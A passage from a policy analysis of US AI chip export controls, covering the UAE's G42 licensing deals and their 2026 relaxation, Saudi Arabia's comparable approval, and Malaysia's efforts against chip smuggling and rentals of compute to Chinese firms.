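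Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Alper and Nellis that the 2026 draft could help stop diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But because the license requirements covered the whole world, he worried that the administration meant to use them as "negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security." He objected to a general rule that left officials free to strike special deals under it.

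Opponents of the Diffusion Rule objected to its terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, called Biden's AI policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and wanted to share American technology with trusted countries. The industry feared losing sales. The uniform cap was also crude, because it allowed India, with more than 1.4 billion people, the same 50,000 chips as a country of one million.

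The argument about lost sales is stronger for small orders than for large ones. Huawei makes too few chips to have supplied many buyers who wanted 100,000 and ran into an American cap, but it could supply a buyer who wanted 500. The Diffusion Rule did not restrict orders of that size, whereas the 2026 draft would have required either a license or monitoring and special software. The draft therefore risked driving away customers who could buy from Huawei instead.

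Neither rule lasted long, so it is harder to call either one predictable. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) advised clients in January 2025 to prepare for the Diffusion Rule, because the policy concerns behind it would still motivate the new administration. This was reasonable advice, and Trump's officials did later draft their own worldwide licensing system. But a company that followed it spent up to three and a half months preparing for a rule that nobody enforced. In the repeated game, this kind of unpredictability weakens the patron's threats, and foreign governments had good reason in 2025 and 2026 to expect more of it from Washington.

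The security standards for validated operators were probably the part most worth keeping. They specified who had to act, tied a large reward to something inspectors could check, and would have worked without country rankings or national caps. The 2026 draft kept inspections but made the largest purchases conditional on investment. After its withdrawal, governments had no published schedule of how many chips a given promise would bring. The Commerce Department had said in March that it wanted to formalize the approach of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Without a rule, a partner that wanted a very large number of chips had to negotiate its own deal.

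## The United Arab Emirates and G42

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) negotiated its own deal. Its main buyer of chips is G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. American officials wanted G42 to give up Chinese equipment, then approved chips for it under security conditions. In July 2026, they stopped requiring the licenses that carried those conditions. CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions* calls the UAE a critical test case for dealing with ambitious countries that want good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

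### The F-35 talks

The United States had already tried to use a sale of fighter jets to limit the UAE's use of Chinese technology. In January 2021, just before Joe Biden became president, the UAE signed an agreement to buy 50 F-35s as part of an arms package worth about $23 billion. Biden's officials were willing to go ahead but first wanted assurances that the UAE would reduce Huawei's role, because they feared that the company's equipment in Emirati phone networks could help China gather information about the aircraft. They also wanted limits on how the UAE could use the jets.

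Emirati officials suspended the talks in December 2021, citing the cost, the technical requirements and restrictions on their sovereignty. That month the UAE ordered 80 Rafale fighters from France. The Rafale is not a stealth aircraft like the F-35, but it was good enough that the UAE could refuse the terms for the F-35.

### G42 gives up Huawei

G42 accepted a similar demand less than three years later. It removed Huawei equipment and moved computing work to Microsoft's cloud before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board in April 2024, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. Microsoft said a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments backed the deal.

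The UAE had no French alternative this time, since no one outside the United States could supply comparable AI chips in large numbers. But replacing one company's servers also costs far less than rebuilding a national phone network, and Microsoft was investing in G42. The two episodes fit the idea that clients concede more when they have no other supplier, though the difference in cost could explain much of the contrast.

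Outsiders have little direct evidence that G42 cut its Chinese ties completely. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress in February 2026 that, to the best of his knowledge and after thorough due diligence, it had. His administration wanted to sell chips to G42, so he was not a neutral witness. Microsoft's investment in G42 is somewhat better evidence, because Microsoft had audit rights and its own technology at risk.

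The most specific conditions known from this period come from a weak source. GIXtools' *US approves export of AI chips to UAE amid Microsoft-G42 partnership*, an anonymous repost of a news report, describes a license issued in September 2024 for a site in the UAE that Microsoft operated as part of its partnership with G42. The license reportedly barred people from China and other countries under an American arms embargo from accessing the building or the chips, and required Microsoft to keep people associated with the Chinese government from using the chips to train models. If the account is right, the license made an American company responsible for enforcing both restrictions.

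### The framework of May 2025

President Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, two days after his administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule. The two governments announced a partnership and a plan for an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts. The Commerce Department's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* sets out the terms in four short paragraphs. The first one-gigawatt data center would have to meet "robust US security standards," and a working group would begin monitoring progress within 30 days.

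The Commerce Department's longer announcement, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), adds promises about end use. The UAE would take strict measures against diversion, and the two governments would improve checks on who used the computers. The campus would reserve its compute for the largest American cloud companies and other approved providers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said American companies would operate the data centers.

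Reuters' *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* reports that, according to the White House, the UAE also committed to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those it built at home. Reuters' sources said the UAE might be allowed to import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year.

The investment promise was the easiest of these to check, because anyone can compare the size of two data centers. The security promise depended on standards that neither announcement specified. According to UAE Perspectives, a publication carrying the UAE ambassador's account, Emirati officials called their side of the security promise the "Regulated Technology Environment," a set of rules that approved organizations would have to follow when they bought American technology. Neither government mentioned evaluations of AI models.

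### Licenses with unpublished conditions

Chip exports to the UAE proceeded slowly. In October 2025 the administration approved them for a small number of companies there, and G42 was reportedly not among them. The administration evidently trusted American companies in Abu Dhabi with the chips before it trusted an Emirati company. A spokesperson responded that G42 had the protocols to both house and own the most advanced chips safely, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025).

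Microsoft announced its license in early November. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025) reported that a Microsoft executive called it a "first step" toward approvals for others and credited the company's work on cybersecurity and physical security. Fortune (2025) reported that the UAE's access was also tied to its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects, about two and a half times the country's annual output. In an interview broadcast the day before Fortune's report, Trump had said that nobody outside the United States would get the most advanced chips.

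On November 19, the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced that G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, Nvidia's top chip at the time. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which the department was still "engaging with" the companies about at the time of the announcement. The Edge Singapore reported that people familiar with the matter would not describe the conditions. G42 said that its Regulated Technology Environment would govern the chips and that it had been approved under the department's guidelines.

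The approval covered 35,000 chips, about 7% of the 500,000 a year that officials had reportedly discussed, and the Middle East Institute called it modest by comparison. A small first delivery made sense for the patron because G42 would lose its chance at several hundred thousand more chips if it misused these.

In February 2026, G42 then went beyond what anyone had publicly asked of it by announcing a system to monitor its chips, verify their location and track them cryptographically (Circuit, *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*). The system would let American officials see whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly. Helberg told Congress that G42 was doing this "on a voluntary basis" and that it could become a model for others (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). However, the system was still a plan when Helberg praised it,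 and neither G42 nor the US government appears to have published any results from it.

G42's first chips under the November approval reached the UAE in May 2026, according to *美國升級阿聯酋出口地位 Core42稱強化AI供應鏈安全* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. G42 had held them for at most ten weeks when the United States lifted the license requirement in July.

### The July 2026 rule

American export rules sort countries into groups. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, in force since July 10, removed the UAE from groups D:3 (chemical and biological weapons concerns) and D:4 (missile technology concerns) and moved it into A:5, which consists mainly of close American allies.

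On its own, the change would have removed the chip license requirement for the entire UAE, because the Bureau of Industry and Security was enforcing that requirement only for destinations in certain D country groups and exempted members of group A:5. So the bureau kept a separate license requirement for the UAE and exempted a list of approved recipients.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | End of approval |
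|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license needed | None set |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license needed | None set |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No license needed | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, an AI investment company in Abu Dhabi | License needed, with a promise of favorable review | Not applicable |
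| Everyone else, including other state-owned companies | License needed | Not applicable |

Government agencies and the eight American companies can also receive certain military, space and industrial goods without individual licenses. G42 and Core42 cannot.

A chip shipment is exempt only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. For example, Core42 can import 2,000 chips for its own data center, but an unlisted bank in Dubai needs a license to import 50. The buyer of record and any intermediaries don't have to be listed. This makes ordinary trade easier but leaves room for intermediaries like the ones that handled IBM's computers on their way to a Russian weapons laboratory.

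Other companies can apply to join the list. The commerce secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The bureau is to consider an applicant's track record and ability to comply. The Defense and Energy departments, which normally review license applications, have no stated role.

Approved recipients still need a license for the uses and users that the regulations restrict everywhere, such as certain military and weapons-related ones. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the usual bans on evasion and on knowingly helping others break the rules also remain. But the rule does not require G42 or Core42 to protect model weights, report to the U.S. government or allow model evaluations.

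The change may also have released G42 from its promises about the chips it received in May, since under Part 750 old license conditions lapse along with the license requirement. The rule's effect is less clear when the exemption covers only listed companies and one company's listing expires. Neither government has published a separate agreement that preserves the conditions.

### Becoming an American company

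G42's and Core42's approval expires 270 days after the rule took effect, unless the bureau gives other notice. To keep it, they must "become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, or apply again. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule doesn't define the phrase. It could mean registering a company in Delaware, moving the headquarters or selling a majority of the shares.

Emirati officials reportedly promised that American investors would own most of G42. Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake already own shares. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, but were also considering setting up a new company in the United States, according to TNW. G42 would not comment, and it does not appear to have made either change since.

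American law reaches an American parent company more easily than an Emirati one. Prosecutors could demand an American parent's records and charge its managers. A new American company controlled by the same people in Abu Dhabi would extend that reach less, especially if its documents and staff stayed there. Even real American ownership would not guarantee careful behavior, since IBM's Moscow subsidiary supplied a weapons laboratory.

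The deadline gives G42 a strong reason to comply until April, since a serious violation would hurt its chances of renewal. It also gives G42 a reason to buy chips early, because the rule doesn't limit how many it can import before then. Construction probably limits early purchases more than the law does. G42's chief executive said in January that the first deliveries would help bring 200 megawatts online, a fifth of the planned capacity of the first data center.

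If G42 becomes an American company, it will presumably no longer need to renew. Access now ends if Washington does nothing, but Washington would then have to amend the rule or remove G42 from the list to end it. It would lose significant leverage over a company that will by then have many more chips.

Washington has changed the rules again since July. The November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips applies to data centers worldwide, so it probably covers approved buyers in the UAE. Hancock (2026) reports in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE* that several members of Congress want to go further and are trying to add chip controls to the annual defense bill.

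### What happened to each promise

| Promise | What Washington asked | What is public | Evidence of compliance | After July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of sites and models | "Robust" standards in the framework, "rigorous" requirements in the 2025 approval | The existence of the requirements, but not their content | G42 says its security framework was approved; no published audit | No published condition on G42 or Core42; both say they will keep their safeguards |
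| No diversion of chips | Strict measures to prevent it | G42's plan to track chips and verify their location | Helberg's testimony about the plan | General export rules and voluntary monitoring |
| Control over customers | Identity checks; compute reserved for American and approved cloud companies | The commitment, but no list of customers | None published | General rules and, since November, a license requirement for large Chinese customers |
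| No Huawei equipment at G42 | Removal | Statements by companies and officials | Microsoft's investment and Helberg's testimony | No condition in the rule; Microsoft's audit rights may help |
| Reports to the Commerce Department | Regular compliance reporting | Only that G42 had to report | None published | No published duty |
| Evaluations of models | Nothing in the published terms | Nothing | None | Nothing |

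Most of the evidence on G42's compliance comes from the company itself or from officials who wanted the deal to succeed. That doesn't mean G42 broke its promises, and no public evidence shows that it has diverted an American chip. But the public would have had no way to find out if G42 had missed a reporting deadline or left a server room badly guarded.

The gap on evaluations could become more important if G42 gets enough chips to train its own frontier model, because no published term would require it to let American or other outside experts test that model before release. The Emirati government can also import chips for its own agencies indefinitely without a license. When officials drafted the framework, they seem to have thought mainly about China getting access to American technology, and hardly at all about what an Emirati model might do.

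### Did Washington give up the safeguards?

In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Just Security, 2026), Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy argue that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions on its earlier shipments. The export licenses had limited Chinese remote access, and those limits ended with the licenses. They also expect model weights to become harder to protect, because the US government can see less of what happens in the data centers and has less authority to intervene. They found no new Emirati security commitments in return, and no visible concessions on China or Russia.

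The Commerce Department disagrees that it took a risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion and misuse. The bureau also has an export control officer in the country who works with local authorities. Most Emirati companies still need a license and G42's approval is temporary, so the rule is more cautious than the critics' phrase "near-unfettered access" suggests.

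*US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, called some of the commentary "inaccurate." According to 商傳媒, he said the company had built its security and compliance measures with help from the US government and Microsoft and would not relax them because of the new status. G42 also promised to maintain "rigorous safeguards."

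The two sides are partly talking about different things, since Al Kaissi was describing Core42's practices and the critics were describing what Washington can compel the company to do. A company can keep its guards and firewalls after it is no longer required to have them. The public record supports the critics on the narrower claim that the government gave up binding license conditions and now relies on voluntary promises.

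How much this matters will depend on the cost of each safeguard. Core42 has a commercial reason to keep protecting American companies' models, but less reason to turn down a lucrative customer with unclear Chinese ties or to keep paying for a monitoring system that lets American officials see its business. The critics' point about remote access was strongest between July and November. Since then, the new rule has covered the largest Chinese customers, but a customer below its threshold of roughly 570 chips could still avoid it.

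Some American officials apparently shared the critics' concerns. An August 2026 letter to Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites a Politico report that staff had warned of major security risks before the White House approved the change. The letter also cites reports that American intelligence had intercepted communications about a Chinese plan to steal technology and AI algorithms through G42. Such a plan would not show that G42 was willing to help, but it would make strong security more important and relying on voluntary security riskier.

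### War, investment and the Trump family

The Commerce Department gave the UAE's help in the war with Iran, which Washington calls Operation Epic Fury, as one of its main reasons for the rule. The timing fits this explanation. *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (Semafor, 2026) reports that Abu Dhabi had lobbied for the change for years without success. After the war began, Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by TNW. The rule followed within months. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also connects the rule to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran.

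As with Pakistan in the 1980s, a war made the UAE more useful to the United States, which then treated it more generously. The important difference is that Pakistan had broken a promise, whereas nobody has shown that the UAE did.

The war also made the chips less valuable to the UAE. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the UAE, and Iran threatened the Abu Dhabi campus. Before the war, connecting a 100-megawatt data center took about 22 months in the UAE and two years in the United States, according to a model that Leber and his colleagues cite. They calculate that a six-month delay, somewhat higher building costs and war insurance would make a data center in the UAE less profitable than an American one. Washington may therefore have wanted to rescue investments that the war had put at risk.

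The second explanation is investment. When the department announced the July rule, it said that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise to match its data centers with investments in American ones, but it did not mention any new security promise. Officials had also reportedly pressed the UAE on its investments before approving the first chips. But the $1.4 trillion pledge was already more than a year old, so it explains why Washington was receptive better than it explains why the rule came in July. The announcement also doesn't show how much of the money had arrived. The rule describes the UAE as a source of foreign direct investment worth over $1 trillion, while Semafor describes a similar sum as a pledge.

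A third explanation is the Trump family's business. Shortly before Trump returned to office, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump family and the family of the president's envoy Steve Witkoff. Leber and his colleagues put the price at half a billion dollars. Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee compiled a timeline of such deals and American favors. For example, the UAE had lobbied for a faster approval process for foreign investors, and the Treasury announced one less than a week after a $2 billion deal involving World Liberty, the crypto exchange Binance and MGX. MGX also got its promise of favorable license reviews in the July rule.

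Helberg rejected the suggestion of a connection. He told Congress that the administration wanted to export AI chips anyway, so the UAE hadn't obtained anything it couldn't have had otherwise. No authority has found improper conduct, and a timeline can't show what officials would have done without the deals. The stake and the investment pledge also came well before the rule. The stake still weakens the threat behind any American condition, because a client with money in the president's family business may reasonably doubt that the president would punish it.

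These explanations can all be partly true. The least convincing is that G42 earned the change by complying with its chip license, since it had held the chips only briefly. Its earlier break with Huawei and its February monitoring plan may have helped, but the department emphasized military and commercial ties more.

### Saudi Arabia's smaller deal

Saudi Arabia is a useful comparison with the UAE because its approval, on November 19, 2025, was for the same number of chips, with the same general description of the conditions. Humain had publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington that week, and Newswav's *Saudi AI firm Humain signs major Nvidia chip deal after US approval* reports that he secured a civil nuclear agreement and purchases of F-35 jets, which the UAE had failed to get. Humain received at least some of its chips in December,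 five months before G42 did.

Yet Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's new export status in July. Both countries were suffering from the war, so exposure to Iranian attacks cannot explain the difference. Israel didn't get it either, although it fought Iran alongside the United States, so military help alone was evidently not enough. (Israel also had less need of it, because it already belonged to another group, A:6, that the bureau exempted from chip licensing.)

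Several differences remain. The UAE had been a Major Defense Partner since 2024, a status it then shared only with India. Leber and his colleagues describe the UAE as a close and vocal supporter of the war. G42 had spent longer working with American companies on security, had offered to let Washington monitor its chips, and was reportedly prepared to accept American owners. Its chairman also had a financial link to the president's family. Because the comparison covers only two countries, we can't tell which difference mattered most.

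The unequal treatment may not last. Leber and his colleagues expect Saudi Arabia, Israel and other Gulf states to ask for the same status, and Morgan Lewis advises companies to treat the UAE rule as a template for other partners. If Saudi Arabia gets the same terms without offering more on security, other partners will learn that influence in Washington matters more than a good compliance record.

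Humain has reduced its immediate plans. In November 2025 it discussed 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years. According to Hancock, in October 2026 it announced about 27,000, with 84 megawatts of capacity, starting at the end of the year and growing from mid-2027. That would fit within the 35,000 it already has permission to buy. Humain will be installing those chips under license conditions during some of the same months in which G42 can import any number without such conditions.

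## Malaysia and the policing of end use

G42 is a single company whose chairman is near the top of the Emirati government, so the UAE can keep most of its promises about chips by restraining itself. In Malaysia, the data centers belong to many private firms, some foreign, which rent space and computing power to customers the government may not know about. When American officials asked Malaysia to stop diversion, they were asking it to police those firms, some of which earned substantial revenue from the customers Washington objected to.

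### Why chips and Chinese customers met in Johor

Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, puts data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 at 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion). Much of the construction is in Johor, a state that lies across a narrow strait from Singapore and has the land and electricity that Singapore lacks.

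Chinese companies were natural customers because American rules kept them from importing the best chips, while a Malaysian company could import the same chips without a license until November 2026.

In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed about 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Most of this was ordinary business, since international companies often centralize their invoices. But it meant that the buyer, the chips and their users could be in three different countries.

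Renting chips was even easier than buying them. The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore lawfully rent chips in Johor that it could not have shipped to Shenzhen.

The Wall Street Journal described one such arrangement in June 2025. Four Chinese engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March with suitcases full of hard drives that held data for training an AI model. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center. The engineers planned to take the trained model home, and the chips would stay in Malaysia.

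### The Singapore fraud case

Smuggling means physically moving chips to China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. K. Shanmugam, the minister for home affairs and law, said the servers came from Dell and Supermicro, probably contained Nvidia chips, and had gone on to Malaysia. He did not know whether they had stayed there. The case involved about $390 million. If a server with eight chips costs around $300,000, that would buy about 10,000 chips.

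Prosecutors charged the men with fraud because Singapore does not consider itself bound to enforce another country's unilateral export controls. Lying to a supplier is a crime there whatever the goods are, so the police could act without adopting American law. A fraud charge requires a lie, however, so it would not apply if the supplier knew where the servers were going and sold them anyway.

The police began investigating after an anonymous tip. Singapore has one of the most capable governments in Asia, so the case suggests that even good customs officers can miss very large shipments when the paperwork looks normal.

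### Malaysia's permit rule

In March 2025 Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, told the Financial Times that the United States wanted his government to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In early July, reporters learned that Washington was considering limits on AI chips for Malaysia and Thailand. Malaysia announced its own controls about a week later (Chee, 2025, *Malaysia Puts US AI Chips On Tighter Export Control*).

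From July 14, anyone exporting high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or moving them through the country, needed a permit, according to The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025). Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* explains that the ministry relied on a "catch-all" section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods not on Malaysia's control list only when someone knows or reasonably believes that they may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Anyone with such knowledge or suspicion must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance.

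Suppose a trader in Johor wants to send 50 servers to Shenzhen. An honest trader who suspects a forbidden use would notify the ministry and wait, but a smuggler would declare the servers as ordinary computers. Malaysia could punish the smuggler afterward, but its customs officers would first have to find the servers. A defense lawyer could also argue that training a commercial chatbot has nothing to do with weapons of mass destruction.

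The directive covers chips that leave Malaysia or pass through it. It did not affect companies like the one that rented the 300 servers.

| | Smuggled chips | Chips rented to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips end up | China | Malaysia |
| American law before November 2026 | Illegal without a license | Generally lawful |
| Malaysia's July 2025 directive | Notice and a permit | Not covered |
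| American law since November 19, 2026 | Still illegal without a license; delivery to Malaysia now usually needs one too | License needed for large amounts of computing power |

Malaysia does not appear to have prosecuted anyone under the directive.

### The trade agreement of October 2025

Malaysia made a much broader promise three months later. Article 5.2 of the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) commits Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not undermine them. Malaysia must also cooperate in restricting its nationals' dealings with firms on the Entity List, the American trade blacklist. In return, the United States "may" take this cooperation into account when it administers its own export controls, but the article does not guarantee Malaysia any chips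 or easier licenses.

Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) soon gave Malaysians a milder account. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA’s Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) describes Article 5.2 as merely a commitment to cooperate, subject to Malaysian law, with Malaysia keeping the power to decide. This reading has some basis, because the article says that Malaysia will act "through its domestic regulatory process." But the ministry left out the promise to align with *all* American controls. The two governments could each explain the same text differently at home, much as the United States and Israel did with the word "introduce."

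The promise is probably not legally binding yet. The agreement enters into force 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. It was still unratified in June 2026 (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026). In July, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the government would study the agreement and consult members of parliament before deciding (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026). Neither government appears to have announced since then that the agreement has entered into force.

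Both governments still use the agreement when it suits them. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs on which the agreement's 19% rate was based. On November 25 American trade officials proposed new tariffs of up to 18% on Malaysian goods, and said the tariffs might go up to 25% if officials found Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that Johari wants to keep the total at or below the agreed 19%. American officials plan to set the final rate in the first quarter of 2027.

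Ratification would give Malaysia little protection. The agreement lets either side impose additional tariffs for reasons such as national security, and either can leave with 180 days' notice.

### How many chips reached China?

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (Center for a New American Security, June 2025), estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The median estimate was 140,000, more than the largest training cluster of that year contained. Grunewald and Fist relied heavily on press reports and other public evidence, so they had to judge how much smuggling had gone unreported.

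The lower end of the range looks too low, because the Singapore case alone may have involved about 10,000 chips, though it is unclear how many reached China or when. The Financial Times provides another rough check. Using sales contracts, company filings and interviews, it found in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. At $300,000 to $500,000 for an eight-chip server, that would be about 16,000 to 27,000 chips, or 64,000 to 107,000 a year. This annual rate is below the median estimate for 2024, but the newspaper counted only sales for which it had evidence.

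These figures cover all routes into China, so they can't show how many chips went through Malaysia. They also leave out rented chips, through which a country could supply Chinese developers with a great deal of computing power even if it stopped all smuggling.

American prosecutors have brought several cases that give an idea of the methods:

- In November 2025 they charged four people in Florida with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. About 400 A100s had allegedly arrived before investigators stopped later shipments.
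- In December 2025 they announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The same day, President Trump said he would allow sales of H200s to approved customers in China.
- In March 2026 they charged three people connected with Supermicro, including one of its founders, over servers sold through a company in Southeast Asia. That company had bought about $2.5 billion worth. According to the indictment, the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors.

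Three cases are a small sample, and charges do not establish guilt. But the alleged sums grew much larger as investigators moved from small traders to industry insiders. If the Supermicro charges are true, the most useful witnesses were probably in the seller's own offices, where Malaysian customs officers have no authority.

### From the state to the operator

American rules on Chinese customers outside China were confusing for much of this period. Since November 2023, a chip sold to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia had needed a license, as did a chip sent to China. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some companies wondered whether this older requirement had lapsed too, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). About a year later, on May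 31, 2026, American officials published guidance confirming that it still applied. However, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did not require legitimate data center operators to stop using the chips they had.

The guidance left unclear whether a Malaysian firm could own chips and run them entirely for one Chinese customer. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor. This arrangement could be seen as a lawful rental or as a purchase for Alibaba that required a license. An inspector who counted the chips or checked their location would have found them all in place, because only the customer was in another country.

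The rule of November 19, 2026 makes the distinction less important, because large rentals to Chinese companies now need a license too. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Chinese engineers used 300 servers. If each contained eight H100s, the total was about 2,400, so the same arrangement would now need a license.

The exporter has to find out who will use the data center and who owns those customers, and the operator is responsible for any customers it takes on later. An operator that served large Chinese customers before the rule has until February 17, 2027 to get a license or "face future export restrictions," in the words of the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau considers applications case by case. The rule also applies when a local company builds American chips into its own servers, as Morrison Foerster explains.

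An operator could try to stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's 1,500 chips among three buildings. Because the rule counts linked sites together, this would work only if the buildings stayed unconnected. The customer could not easily train one large model that way, though it could run many copies of a trained model.

The rule moves much of the burden away from the Malaysian government. Malaysia could have stopped large rentals to Chinese companies itself only by banning a profitable business that American law allowed, and then checking the ownership of every customer. The US government now makes the exporter and the operator do the checking. It can also punish a single operator by refusing it new chips, which is a serious threat to a company that plans to expand.

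The Malaysian government still bears some responsibility. Malaysia is one of five countries where advanced chips now need a license even if the buyer has no Chinese customers. American-owned companies are exempt if the shipments are reported, which must be done monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). An honest Malaysian operator in Johor therefore needs a license that an American-owned company nearby does not. This may make diversion easier to control, but it also gives American companies an advantage over local competitors, whatever officials intended.

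### Malaysia's response

By the time the rule came out, American officials suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company with operations in Malaysia, of passing Nvidia chips to Chinese users. The New York Times had reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products and that Singapore's police were investigating it. Nvidia said at the time that it had found no sign of diversion.

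On November 13 Malaysia said it was working with Singapore and the United States against smuggling. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that, according to banking executives, about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centers had already stalled. Five days later, Johari said that operators should comply with the American rule, although the Malaysian government had long said it recognized only United Nations sanctions.

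The United States also blacklisted seven companies, including Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and another Malaysian firm, MSFusion. On November 24, Malaysia urged data centers to cut their links with all seven (Hürriyet Daily News, *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*). It advised operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). But this was advice rather than an order, and it covered only companies that Washington had already identified.

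### Unwilling, unable or divided?

Malaysia has been partly unable and partly unwilling to enforce its promises, and the two problems need different responses. Threats will do little good against a client that is unable to enforce a promise, because it needs training, equipment and information, while an unwilling client already has the means and needs a stronger reason to use them.

The timing of Malaysia's actions suggests that it had been unwilling to do more. It introduced its permit rule about a week after reports of American limits, and issued its advice on blacklisted companies after the United States had acted. Since it could move this quickly under pressure, it could probably have done more beforehand. Malaysia also gave up little with either measure, because neither required a data center to turn away a Chinese customer that was not on an American list.

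Limited enforcement capacity plausibly explains at least some of the smuggling. Singapore needed a tip to find its $390 million case, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly deceived inspectors with fake servers. A Malaysian customs officer who sees a legal import arrive with correct papers has little reason to suspect that it will leave again. It would also be unfair to call Malaysia's inaction on rented chips before November 2026 a breach, because the United States itself generally allowed such rentals and the agreement in which Malaysia promised to follow American controls was not in force.

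Divided interests best explain the overall pattern. The trade ministry administers the Strategic Trade Act and also promotes foreign investment. The Malaysian Investment Development Authority, whose main job is to attract investors, was the body that had to warn operators about the seven companies. Officials there have a reason to act against a smuggler who embarrasses the country, but much less reason to ask who is behind a large tenant that pays its bills.

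The firms' interests also differ from the country's. An operator that secretly serves a forbidden customer keeps the whole gain, while every data center in Malaysia shares the penalty if Washington tightens its rules. Even a government that wants to comply will have trouble stopping such an operator unless it can punish the operator directly. The November rule gives American officials a way to punish operators directly, but the countrywide license requirement also penalizes companies that did nothing wrong.

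The coming months should give better evidence of Malaysia's intentions. The February deadline for existing data centers falls in the same quarter that American officials plan to decide on Malaysia's tariffs. If Malaysia investigates operators that Washington has not named, that would suggest it earlier lacked mostly information or capacity. If it only repeats the American blacklist, divided interests will seem the more likely explanation.

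## The June 2026 withdrawal of American models from foreign users

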